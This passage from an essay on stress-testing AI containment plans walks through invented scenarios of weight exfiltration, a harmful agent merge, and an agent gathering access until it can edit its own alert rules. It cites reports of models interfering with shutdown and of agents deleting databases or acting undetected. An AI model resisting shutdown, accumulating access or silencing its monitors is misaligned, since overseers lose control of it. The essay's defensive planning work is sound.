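Rechecking them at 20 minutes each would take about 71 person-hours. Four reviewers working six hours a day would finish in three days, one day after the release. Unless somebody pauses the agent, which averages about ten merges a day, it would add another 30 in that time, and those would take another ten hours to review. Twenty minutes may also be too short. If the first change got through a review of that length, a second one just as long could miss the same things, and doubling the time would raise the 71 hours to 143.

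Once the pair have a figure of 71 hours, they can see decisions that the plan doesn't mention. Somebody has to take reviewers off other work and choose which changes to recheck first. If 30 of the changes touch logging, access or alerts, two people can recheck those in a day, before the release. Somebody also has to decide whether to release with 184 changes unchecked. The product manager is responsible for the release date and the security team for raising concerns about it, but the plan authorises neither to hold the release.

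The maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, had to do a recheck like this in 2021, after University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted faulty code as an experiment on the project's review process. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board had to re-review 435 contributions associated with the university. At the invented rate of 20 minutes each, that would take 145 hours. Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, gives a lower count of over 150 patches, which took about seven dozen developers to review promptly. On either count, the amount of work depended on how much the contributors had submitted over the years, and hardly at all on how many bad changes had started the affair.

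The Linux case also shows how hard it is to compile the list. According to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, a notice on the Linux news site LWN, the board reviewed all known earlier contributions by the researchers who wrote the paper. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the findings comprehensive with one exception, a visiting student's account that had sent four patches. The invented developer could easily miss changes in the same way. If some of the agent's changes carry the name of the engineer who gave it the task, 214 is a minimum. The developer also counts only from the harmful merge, whereas the board reviewed earlier work, and the plan gives no reason to start there.

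This also affects clause 4, because alerts depend on logs. For 21 days nobody has known whether the logs were complete, so the lack of alerts in that period proves very little. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies' practices call for shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity by an agent, but the invented plan has no response to a monitor that stops working.

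### Six extensions of access in ten days

In the third scenario, the agent, or an engineer working with it, makes six requests over ten days to extend the agent's access. Each request has a sensible purpose and goes to the owner of the system concerned, as clause 1 requires. There is no alert or sudden incident during this time.

| Day | Extension | Approved by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the build logs | Build team | Diagnose a failed build |
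| 2 | Edit the test settings | Quality team | Repair an outdated test |
| 4 | Read customers' bug reports | Support team | Reproduce a fault |
| 6 | Start extra cloud machines | Infrastructure team | Run slow tests in parallel |
| 8 | Restart failed release jobs | Release team | Avoid waiting overnight |
| 10 | Edit the alert rules for its own service | Monitoring team | Silence a warning that fires every hour |

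By day 10 the agent can change the code, the tests that check it, the job that releases it and the alerts that would report a problem with it. Nobody would have granted all of this access in one request, but the requests went separately to six owners, and each can show that they followed the plan.

General advice on access doesn't easily catch this problem, because each of the six extensions in the example is narrow and the access is broad only when they are added together. CISA and partner agencies advise organisations not to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A grant that breaks this rule is often easy to spot. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said that the agent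 had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. A reviewer could have found that permission on a list and objected to it.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may halt a running system and on what evidence, lists a similar case among six ways a stop can fail. An ordinary assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, and no single step justifies stopping it. Perez also cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. That monitor tracked agents' actions, not their permissions, but the result makes it plausible that a trigger based on a running total can work.

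But someone first has to see the total, and the invented developer's approvals are spread across six teams' records. Saul advises organisations to catalogue the identities under which their AI systems act, such as service accounts and access keys, before any incident. A catalogue would also have helped on the Saturday night, because without one, an engineer revoking the agent's credentials after day 10 has to find and phone six owners, which takes an hour at ten minutes a call.

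### The findings

The pair hold their session on 2 March and record ten findings. Most need only new wording, which they can retest at a desk two weeks later. The two that concern unchecked facts need a live drill.

| Clause | Fault | Class | Repair owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | The plan allows 90 minutes, and the copy takes 83 | Impossible timing | Head of security | 16 March |
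| 6 | No role may suspend a workload | Unowned decision | Chief technology officer | 16 March |
| 5 | "Serious" has no definition, and "leadership" is nobody in particular | Unowned decision | Chief technology officer | 16 March |
| 3 | No action follows if forbidden traffic appears | Missing response | Head of security | 16 March |
| 7 | Nobody knows whether revoking credentials ends a running transfer | Unchecked reliance | Infrastructure lead | 30 March, live |
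| 6 and 8 | Suspending a job may erase what the review needs | Conflicting clauses | Head of security | 16 March |
| 2 | No response covers past merges after one proves harmful | Missing response | Head of engineering | 16 March |
| None | No role may hold a release | Unowned decision | Head of product | 16 March |
| 4 | Alerts depend on logs that the agent's own changes can affect | Unchecked reliance | Head of security | 30 March, live |
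| 1 | Accumulated access has no trigger, and nobody sees the total | Missing response | Access manager | 16 March |

The missing authority to suspend is the first gap to fix. It would have stalled the response on the Saturday night no matter how slow the transfer was, and it would stall the response even if somebody did notice the agent's accumulated access. It is also the easiest gap to fix, since it takes one sentence and an executive willing to sign it.

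### Rewriting the clauses

The new version keeps the numbering, so that people who know the old plan can find their way around.

| Clause | New wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | System owners approve extensions, which lapse after seven days. The access manager keeps one register of everything the agent can reach. The third extension within 14 days also needs her approval, and she judges the total. |
| 2 | One human reviews every change before it merges. If a merged change proves harmful, the head of engineering pauses the agent's merges that day and appoints someone to list and recheck its other changes, starting with logging, access and alerts. The release manager may hold any release until the recheck ends. |
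| 3 | The agent has no outbound network access except to the package mirror. The on-call engineer treats any other outbound traffic as an incident, whatever its cause. |
| 4 | The on-call engineer acknowledges alerts within five minutes. If she doesn't, the system pages her deputy, who has the same authority. |
| 5 | After a suspension, the engineer informs the duty director, whose name is on the rota. Only the duty director may order a restart, and he records his reasons. |
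| 6 | The on-call engineer may suspend any of the agent's workloads at once, without approval. If she can't explain an alert within 15 minutes of its arrival, she must. She closes the affected system's outbound connection first, then saves each job's logs and memory and stops it from the operations console, along with any jobs scheduled for later. |
| 7 | She then revokes every credential in the access register. |
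| 8 | The security team reviews the incident within 14 days, using the saved copies. |

The plan relies mostly on clause 6, and the clause's division of authority has a precedent in California's oil refineries. Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. Federal law had given workers little more than the right to refuse dangerous work. The on-call engineer corresponds to the operator in charge. The developer could also adopt the other half of the rule by stating in the plan that anyone in the company may call the engineer and recommend a suspension.

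The clause states "may" and "must" separately because each addresses a different fault. "May" gives a confident engineer the authority to act, and "must" bars a hesitant one from waiting for more information until the transfer has finished.

The engineer stops the jobs from a console because telling an agent to stop is unreliable. Perez cites tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even after explicit instructions to allow it. He cautions that the tests were stylised and don't show how common this is in ordinary use. He also describes an overly compliant agent that shut itself down and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A model acts only through the conventional software that runs it, and an operator can stop that software by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model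 produces. Clause 6 mentions scheduled jobs because, as Perez notes, a halted agent leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent.

The new clause 1 would have changed the third scenario on day 4, when the third extension went to the access manager. She might well have approved it, since reading bug reports is fairly harmless. The requests on days 6, 8 and 10 would also have gone to her, and by then she would have seen the test settings, the release jobs and the alert rules together on one list. The expiry date helps less, because with a seven-day limit and no renewals, four of the six extensions would still have been valid on day 10.

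### The first scenario again

On 16 March the pair run the Saturday-night scenario again with the new wording. The alert arrives at 23:00 and the on-call engineer acknowledges it at 23:05. She finds no backup or other job that would explain the traffic, and closes the connection at 23:15, the last minute the clause allows. In those 15 minutes, 180 GB, or 18% of the weights, have left. The security team still has to treat this as an exfiltration, but whoever has the data doesn't have a complete model.

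They then rerun the scenario with the engineer unavailable. She doesn't acknowledge the alert, so the system pages her deputy at 23:05, and the deputy closes the connection at 23:15 with the same loss. When they make the deputy unavailable too, the new plan has no further steps, which becomes an eleventh finding. The plan could add a third person to the rota, or an automatic stop that closes the connection if nobody has acknowledged the alert after 15 minutes. Gruetzemacher recommends that automatic circuit-breakers be easy to reset, and compares them to trading halts on stock markets. Here a reset takes one command, so an unnecessary stop does little damage.

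The repair also depends on the speed of the transfer, which the first run took as given.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy 1 TB | Gone after 90 minutes | Gone after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MB/s | 13 hours 53 minutes | 11% | 2% |
| 200 MB/s | 83 minutes | All | 18% |
| 1,000 MB/s | 17 minutes | All | 90% |
| 2,000 MB/s | 8 minutes | All | All |

Above about 1,100 MB a second, the 15-minute clause fails just as the old plan did. At that speed the event moves faster than people can respond, which is the danger MeriTalk reported from NIST's workshop. The developer can find its own row by looking up the capacity of its outbound link. If the link is fast, no deadline that people can meet will protect the weights, so the developer needs either an immediate automatic stop or a slower link.

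At least one developer, Anthropic, has chosen to limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. It described preliminary limits when it released Claude Opus 4. The weights are so large that a low limit makes copying them slow and conspicuous. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that taking the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. The essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* discusses a stricter version, a cap on the total data a model's servers may send out, which might still allow normal service.

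In the example, a limit of 20 MB a second would have done more than the new deadline. With the limit, only 11% of the weights would have left after 90 minutes, even under the old plan. That plan would still have had nobody to stop the rest, so the limit gives people more time to decide, but someone still has to make the decision.

### What the rerun takes for granted about the alert

The rerun assumes that the alert fires as soon as the transfer starts. A delay of five minutes raises the loss from 18% to 24%. The whole copy escapes only if the delay reaches 68 minutes, so the new clause is fairly robust against a slow alert, but it gives no protection if the alert never fires. The contributor to TechRadar mentions an unauthorised action by one of Anthropic's models that went undetected for 72 days. With a delay that long, it hardly matters whether the plan allows 15 minutes or 90.

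In one of the other two scenarios, a merged change disabled a logging check, and in the other, the agent obtained permission to edit alert rules. If either happened before the Saturday night, the alert might never reach the engineer's phone. A developer that runs each scenario separately could easily pass all three and still fail when two are combined, so the combination is worth saving for the tabletop.

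The rerun also assumes that the engineer can interpret the alert correctly. "Unexplained outbound transfer from weight storage" is clearer than a real alert might be. A real one might give only two numerical addresses and a byte count, and she would have to work out at 23:05 that one of the addresses is the weight store.

### What it takes for granted about the stop

At the desk, she only has to say that she closes the connection, but in the data centre she has to run a command that may need a permission she has never used. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for this, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. The drill has to include teams of agents. In the example, closing the weight store's connection does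 not affect the agent's own machines in the cloud. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop raised the same problem and want more attention paid to credential revocation and to containment based on what an agent has permission to do.

The agencies' practices go further than a rerun on paper. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should replay the incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it, and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. Only such a replay shows whether the engineer's command has any effect.

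The engineer is part of the stop mechanism, and she may not use the authority she now has. In aviation, a pilot whose approach to the runway is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast, should abort the landing and go around. Perez reports that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, although they have the means and are instructed to.

Perez also describes two accidents on the same escalator in a Boston-area station. In February 2026, riders passed a trapped man for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the button. When the escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but they suggest that the developer should have its on-call engineers practise a suspension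 rather than assume they will carry one out because a clause permits it.

### The price of false alarms

An engineer who must suspend whatever she can't explain will sometimes suspend a harmless backup. Suppose the developer's monitors produce 24 alerts of this kind a year, all false, and she explains half within 15 minutes and suspends the agent's work for the other 12. Each suspension lasts two hours, with machines idle at $2,000 an hour and ten engineers waiting at $100 an hour each. That costs $6,000 per suspension, or $72,000 a year. Paying a deputy $500 a week to stay near a laptop adds $26,000, for a total of $98,000.

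If losing the weights would cost the developer $50 million, the new clauses pay for themselves if they prevent one such loss in about 500 years. If they work only half the time, they break even if such a loss would otherwise happen about once in 250 years. All these figures are assumptions, and the alert count is the easiest for a developer to replace because it is in the developer's own logs. With ten times as many alerts, the annual cost rises to $746,000 and the break-even point to one prevented loss in 67 years. The clauses may still be worth that cost, but this is no longer obvious, and a developer in that position should fix its monitors before it tightens its deadlines.

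The scope of the suspension matters at least as much. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation which can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend far too much. If the engineer can't identify the agent's jobs and halts a whole training cluster that costs $50,000 an hour, the 12 false alarms and the deputy cost $1.25 million a year, and the break-even point is one prevented loss in 40 years. The cheapest action is closing the network connection, which comes first in clause 6. Under clause 3 only package downloads may leave the network, so closing the connection should interrupt very little legitimate work. If it interrupts a lot, the developer has learned that clause 3 was not true.

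The accounts also omit how a false alarm affects the person who raised it. An engineer who has stopped her colleagues' work for nothing in January, February and March may look a little longer for an innocent explanation in April. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, made a related point to Security Magazine about another incident-response plan, saying he wanted clear lines on who may shut down network access and on "what political protections exist for the people making those calls". The invented developer could add a sentence to clause 6 stating that managers will not hold a reasonable suspension against the engineer, even if it proves unnecessary. Staff will judge that promise by what happens to the first person who relies on it.

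### What a careful reader would have caught

An attentive expert could reach six of the ten findings in an afternoon of reading the plan, without an exercise. Anyone who checks each clause for who acts, on what trigger and by when will see that clause 6 names nobody and that "serious" and "leadership" are undefined. An experienced security engineer would probably also ask what happens when forbidden traffic appears, whether revoking credentials ends a running transfer, and who saves the evidence. An engineer who had worked in a bank, where the person who enters a payment may not also approve it, might well notice the accumulation of permissions too.

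Reading the plan reveals only part of the timing fault. The two deadlines are in neighbouring clauses, and any reader can add 60 to 30. But 90 minutes is too long only because the transfer takes 83, a figure that depends on the size of the weights and the transfer speed, and the plan mentions neither. To find the fault, a reader would have had to imagine the transfer, which is itself a small walkthrough.

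The remaining three are the recheck of past merges, the authority to hold a release, and the dependence of the alerts on logs that the agent's changes can affect. All three came from the harmful merge scenario, though someone reading the plan could have thought of any of them. The tally is not evidence that a reader would miss them, because whoever invents an example also chooses its faults and how well hidden they are. But reading clause by clause gives a reader little help in finding the release problem, because no clause mentions releases.

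## Why stepping through events can find gaps that reading misses

A simple mathematical model shows why written plans are prone to gaps such as the worked example's missing clause on releases.

### The plan as a partial function

A function gives one output for each input. For a containment plan, the input is a situation and an event, and the output is an action, an owner and a deadline:

f(situation, event) = (action, owner, deadline)

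The situation is whatever was already true when the event occurred, including whether the on-call engineer could hear her phone. A function is total if it has an output for every possible input, and partial if it doesn't. Almost every written plan is partial, as a few entries from the worked example's original plan show.

| Situation | Event | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer has her phone | An alert arrives | Answer it | On-call engineer | 60 minutes |
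| The engineer is out of reach | An alert arrives | None | None | None |
| Leadership is on the line | The engineer reports a transfer | Suspend affected workloads | None | None |
| The change has merged | Someone finds that it is harmful | None | None | None |

A row with no action means the plan is missing a response, and a row with an action but no owner means the plan doesn't say who makes that decision. Two clauses conflict if they give different outputs for the same input.

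A reader checks whether the instructions already in the plan are sensible. Someone stepping through a scenario starts from a situation and has to look up the response, so they notice when the plan doesn't have one. Ten kinds of event and five yes-or-no conditions make 320 possible situations, and a sixth condition doubles that. Eight broadly worded clauses could cover them all, but a reader would have to work out whether they leave any out.

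Engineers who specify control software have the same problem. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, requires a defined response in every state to every possible input, and also to the absence of any input for a given period. People who write containment plans can easily forget the second case, because most of their clauses start from an alert. In the *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues ask how long the software waits for an expected input and when it starts counting. For a containment plan, the equivalent question is what the on-call engineer does if the monitoring system has sent nothing for an hour.

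There is good evidence that careful readers overlook missing cases. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, US Naval Research Laboratory, 1996) describes a program that checks whether the functions in a specification are defined for every possible input. After two independent teams had systematically reviewed the requirements for a medium-sized Navy application, the program still found missing cases, as well as inputs for which two rules applied at once. The slides *Modeling And Specifying Requirements for Safety Critical Systems* (2013) report 17 missing cases in 36 function definitions, figures that appear to come from the same work.

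This is evidence against relying on readers, but not evidence for scenarios, because the program didn't use any. It checked the definitions exhaustively, which is possible only when the specification is in a formal notation. Nobody has a complete list of the inputs to a plan written in prose, so a developer can test it only on a sample of them, such as a set of scenarios.

Leveson also gives a psychological reason for the oversight. In experiments she cites, people who received an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people who received none, because they trusted it to be complete. One of the experimenters, Fischhoff, used fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail, and found an effect he called "out of sight, out of mind". Even experts overlooked causes missing from the diagram, although they could be expected to know them.

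Reviewing an emergency plan is a different task, but the result should worry anyone who derives scenarios from the plan's listed assumptions. Those scenarios will stay close to what the plan's author had in mind, so it would be sensible to get a few from a colleague who has never read the plan.

### Faults that belong to no single clause

Suppose an event does its damage in time T, and the response consists of steps with deadlines d₁, d₂ and so on, each starting when the previous one ends. If everyone acts at the deadline, the plan works only if

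d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ < T

Each deadline is in its own clause, and T is usually in none, as with the 83-minute transfer in the worked example.

The order of steps can also cause problems. For example, stopping a job can erase the memory that investigators need. A plan with 25 clauses has 600 ordered pairs, and a reader who spent one minute on each would need ten hours. Stepping through an event narrows the search to the few clauses that apply and puts them in sequence.

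General checklists are less useful for finding gaps in sequences of events. Leveson's group has nearly 60 criteria for completeness, but she reports that few absolute criteria exist for sequences and that most depend on the application. She does recommend looking at startup, shutdown and changes from normal to abnormal operation, because most accidents happen then. In a containment plan, the corresponding moments are the decision to invoke the plan and the restart after a suspension.

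Combined permissions have to be assessed as a whole set. The six extensions in the worked example form 57 combinations of two or more, and no system's owner saw any of them. Participants will find the problem only if the scenario runs over several days and someone keeps a running list of the extensions. If the scenario opens with an alert and lasts an hour, they would miss the problem just as a reader would.

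### Plans written to reassure

Some plans have a purpose other than guiding a response. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke describes "fantasy documents", plans in which organisations promise to control disasters they have no realistic means of controlling. Organisations use these plans to convince the public and regulators that dangerous systems are safe.

In an essay for his publisher, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls how he arrived at the idea. While researching the response to Exxon's 1989 tanker spill in Alaska, he found that the town of Valdez, where the oil pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry had plans for spills, and one of them set out what would happen to 4,000 spilled barrels. Weathering and evaporation would remove 400, skimmers would collect 1,000,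 and another 1,000 would disperse. Of the 1,600 that reached the shore, crews would recover 1,500.

Those figures and the remaining 100 barrels add up to 4,000, so a reader checking the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. But the skimmers and shore crews would together recover 62.5% of the oil. Clarke counts 20% as a success and writes that no response on open water had ever been successful. He says that the planners applied assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed waters to large ones with little change, and that the government approved the result.

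A walkthrough at a desk might also pass this plan, because a participant could cite a clause every time someone asked who collects the oil and with what. The fault appears only when somebody asks how anyone knows that skimmers collect a quarter of a large spill. This class of finding is called unchecked reliance.

Questions about the event can expose other fantasies. Guillén (2001), in a review of Clarke's book, describes the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which specified the lines of command and who would replace officials who died. The plan was carefully drafted by the standards of a testable clause, but members of Congress asked which survivors would write letters or pay bills, and who would be there to read them.

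Clarke's cases show that fantasy documents exist, but a dozen or so cases chosen for a book can't show how common they are. Guillén notes that Clarke doesn't dismiss planning and describes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm. Guillén also criticises Clarke for wavering over whether fantasy documents have no effect or make matters worse by lowering vigilance. An AI developer faces a similar temptation to write a fantasy document if it expects the same plan to reassure regulators and to guide an engineer during an incident.

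Exercises can also produce fantasy documents. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that official reports on the lessons of a disaster often serve to prove that some authority has "done something". An after-action report could easily serve the same purpose. The retest date attached to each finding offers some protection against this.

### Work as imagined and work as done

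Even an author who isn't trying to reassure anyone has to describe work that other people do. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is how people assume a job should be done, from work as done, which is how it is actually done. Hollnagel (2017) observes in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* that people quickly notice when their own work departs from their plans for it. People who write procedures usually lack this feedback because they write away from the workplace and without up-to-date knowledge of it.

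*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes aircraft maintenance supervisors who took a mechanic's signature to mean that he had followed the procedure. To the mechanics, it meant that they had finished the job despite missing tools and too little time, often using unofficial notes they shared with each other. Someone who copies a step from the official engineering manual into a containment plan may be making the supervisors' mistake. A facilitator can check for this by asking an engineer how she stopped a job on an ordinary day last week. *Performance Analysis Technique* (Ashraf, 2026) recommends studying normal operations because investigations of known failures overlook the adaptations that usually make the work succeed.

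A plan doesn't necessarily need text for every input. Dekker describes the 1998 crash of an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, after smoke entered the cockpit. The co-pilot preferred a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early, while the captain insisted on working through the checklists. The fire made the aircraft uncontrollable, and all 229 people aboard died. Dekker doesn't claim that the co-pilot's approach would have saved them, since the crew couldn't know how bad the fire was or how much time they had. He also points to naval aircraft carriers, which have a remarkable safety record even though their crews have written down little of what they do. But carrier crews practise their work every day, while an AI developer's staff may never have suspended a major training run, so the staff need more of their procedures in writing.

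### The reviewer who imagines events

Skilled reviewers may already step through events in their heads as they read. Research on expertise supports this. Gary Klein's *Sources of Power*, a book on how experienced people make decisions, describes how they imagine carrying out an option, spot its weaknesses and find ways around them. Someone who has handled twenty security incidents probably can't read a clause on network isolation without imagining staff trying to carry it out on a Saturday night. A developer with such a reviewer will gain less from a formal walkthrough, because the reviewer already does much of one while reading. The premortem, in which a team supposes that its plan has failed and asks why, prompts less experienced people to imagine events in the same way.

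However, the reviewer can accurately imagine only the steps she understands, and knowledge of how a response works is spread over several people. Cutting off a cluster might involve the on-call engineer, the network team, a research manager, the data centre and a lawyer. Suppose, for illustration, that she has an 80% chance of being right about how each of these five does their part. If her errors are independent, she is right about all five only 33% of the time. If the five role-holders each have a 98% chance of being right about their own part, they are all right 90% of the time. She also may not know which step she has wrong, because people tend to overrate their understanding of a mechanism until they have to explain it (the illusion of explanatory depth).

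This reply supports tabletop exercises much more than walkthroughs by two people at a desk, who know only slightly more than the reviewer about other people's work.

### How many scenarios it takes

Suppose that 10% of all possible scenarios would expose a particular gap. A scenario drawn at random then misses it with probability 0.9, and n independent draws all miss it with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding the gap is therefore

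1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

That gives 27% for three scenarios and 88% for twenty. Rarer gaps need far more.

| Share of scenarios that expose the gap | 3 scenarios | 10 scenarios | 20 scenarios | 50 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% | 39% |

The formula holds only if participants notice every gap they meet. If capable people improvise around half of them without noticing, a gap that has a 10% chance of coming up in a scenario has only a 5% chance of being noticed there, and the chance of finding it in twenty scenarios drops from 88% to 64%. This is the practical reason to require participants to cite a clause for every answer.

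The calculation also assumes that scenarios are drawn independently, but organisers choose them and tend to choose similar ones. If twenty scenarios consist of five events in four versions each, and the versions of each event test the same clauses, the chance of finding the gap is only 41%. If a gap shows up only in events that nobody on the team would think of, the chance is zero however many scenarios they write.

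Choosing scenarios deliberately can also find gaps more reliably than choosing them at random. Suppose the possible scenarios fall into ten equally common kinds, and every scenario of one kind exposes the gap. Ten scenarios drawn at random find it 65% of the time, while one scenario of each kind always finds it. An organiser with time for ten scenarios should therefore cover as many kinds as possible, even if three versions of a stolen-weights scenario seem more urgent. The percentages help in judging how much three scenarios might miss, but nobody should report them as the measured coverage of a real exercise.

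### Estimating the faults that remain

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers began applying this method to inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Two teams examine the same document separately, and a fault that both report counts as recaptured.

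Suppose one team finds 12 faults in a containment plan, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it found half of all the faults, and it found 10, there must be 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain.

The estimate depends on the teams working independently and on every fault being equally easy to find. If the plan has ten more faults that neither team can find, because each concerns an event that nobody on either team imagined, the counts are still 12, 10 and 6. The estimate is therefore still 20, but the plan has 30 faults, and 14 of them are undiscovered.

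Even partial blind spots can make the estimate too low. Suppose each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious faults and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 11 faults, and about 8 of those are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 15 faults, of which the teams have already found about 14, but the plan has 30, so about 16 remain. Teams that read the same plan are likely to share blind spots of this kind, because neither sees what the plan leaves out.

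Measurements show the same bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several such formulas on inspections of requirements documents with a known number of defects. The formulas generally gave totals that were too low, and none was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. Even the one they recommend was typically 27% too low with three. A developer with two teams should therefore treat "4 remaining" as a rough minimum, not as a reason to stop looking.

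The estimate can also be too high. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who specialise in different types of defect find fewer defects in common. If one team reads the plan, the other steps through events, and they share only 2 faults instead of 6, the formula gives a total of 60. But the low overlap may mean only that the two methods find different faults, so both teams should use the same method to estimate how many faults remain.

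### What the theory predicts

If this account is right, people who step through events should find more missing responses, and more faults that span several clauses, than people who read the plan for the same length of time. They should be little or no better at finding faults visible in one sentence, such as an undefined word or a reference to a job that no longer exists. They may do worse at this, because a scenario covers only some of the clauses, while a reader sees them all.

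An experiment could contradict this. If scenarios helped people find every kind of fault equally well, the more likely explanation would be that participants paid closer attention. If readers given a good list of events found as many missing responses as people stepping through scenarios, the developer would need the list more than the session. In a tabletop, people who hold the plan's roles should also find faults in how a step is really done, which neither a reader nor two people at a desk would be likely to know about.

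## Controlled experiments on scenario-guided reviewing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares reading an AI containment plan with stepping through events in one. The nearest evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have compared ways of reading requirements documents. These documents describe what a program must do, and reviewers often inspect them before programmers write a large program. A requirements document can fail in much the same ways as a containment plan, for instance by leaving out a situation that later arises.

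Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) caution in *Are the perspectives really different?* that "scenario" in this field means a procedure the reviewer follows while reading, not a sequence of events. The experiments therefore test whether readers with a set task find more faults than readers without one. A walkthrough gives people both a task and an event, and most of these experiments leave out the event.

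### Free reading, checklists and procedures

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested three methods on 48 graduate students in teams of three. The "ad hoc" readers received a list of fault types and otherwise relied on their own experience. The checklist readers also had detailed questions, similar to those that large companies use. Each scenario reader in a team had a different procedure for answering some of those questions. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and another for missing or ambiguous functions.

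Each team inspected two documents, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant (24 pages) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages). The students read alone for up to two hours and then met for up to two more. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the water-level document and 26 in the cruise-control one. All were real mistakes made while writing or adapting the documents, and none were planted.

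In a follow-up, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent, a telecommunications company. The table gives the average share of known faults that each kind of team reported.

| Document | Readers | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | Students | 43% | 41% | 57% |
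| Water level | Professionals | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Cruise control | Students | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Cruise control | Professionals | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The scenario teams did best in every row, but they still missed many faults. On the water-level document, the ad hoc teams found about 18 of the 42 faults and the student scenario teams found about 24, missing about 18.

Checklists did no better than free reading, and among the professionals they did significantly worse, so a page of good questions may be a poor substitute for a walkthrough. Yet checklists can already include questions about events, such as Porter and Votta's example of how a system handles input that arrives faster than it can process it. Perhaps readers can easily answer a question with a quick "yes, that's covered", while a procedure makes them produce something that shows whether it is.

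The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because each percentage for the professionals is an average of only two teams. Porter and Votta also feared that people who had used scenarios could not go back to reading freely, so teams that used them for the first document had to use them again for the second. As a result, they acknowledge that they can't tell whether these teams had more natural ability.

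The professionals found fewer faults than the students with every method, probably because the students were taking a course in formal methods and most of the text was in a formal notation. The advantage of scenarios appeared in both groups, which matters more for an AI developer than the difference between the groups.

According to Regnell and colleagues, the scenario readers in the student experiment were better than everyone else at finding the faults their procedures targeted and about the same at finding the rest. This fits the prediction that a method helps with particular types of fault, and it counts against the idea that scenario readers were merely trying harder.

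### The replications disagree

In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the comparison using the original investigators' materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. Their 30 participants did no better with scenarios, even on the faults the scenarios targeted. Researchers at Linköping also found no advantage in an experiment with 24 students. A Strathclyde team tested 50 participants and found an advantage on the cruise-control document but not on the water-level document.

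Regnell and colleagues describe how Hayes (1999) tried to combine the results, but the effects differed too much between experiments to be treated as measurements of one quantity. Hayes suggested that the American participants knew the notation better, or that they knew cruise control better because it was more common in American cars. The second suggestion fits poorly with the Strathclyde result, where European participants gained from scenarios only on the cruise-control document. Familiarity with the notation is more plausible, but nobody could test either idea with the existing data.

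Regnell and colleagues list eight comparisons of guided reading with free reading or checklists, including the later experiments on reading from an assigned point of view. Five favour the guided method, two show no advantage and one is mixed. These results shouldn't just be counted, because four of the five favourable ones come from researchers at Maryland, where the methods originated, and their partners at Lucent and NASA. Those researchers may have hoped for success, or they may have been better at teaching the methods. Loyalty to the method can't be the whole explanation, because Lanubile belonged to the team behind the NASA study and still found no advantage at Bari.

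### Reading as a tester, a designer or a user

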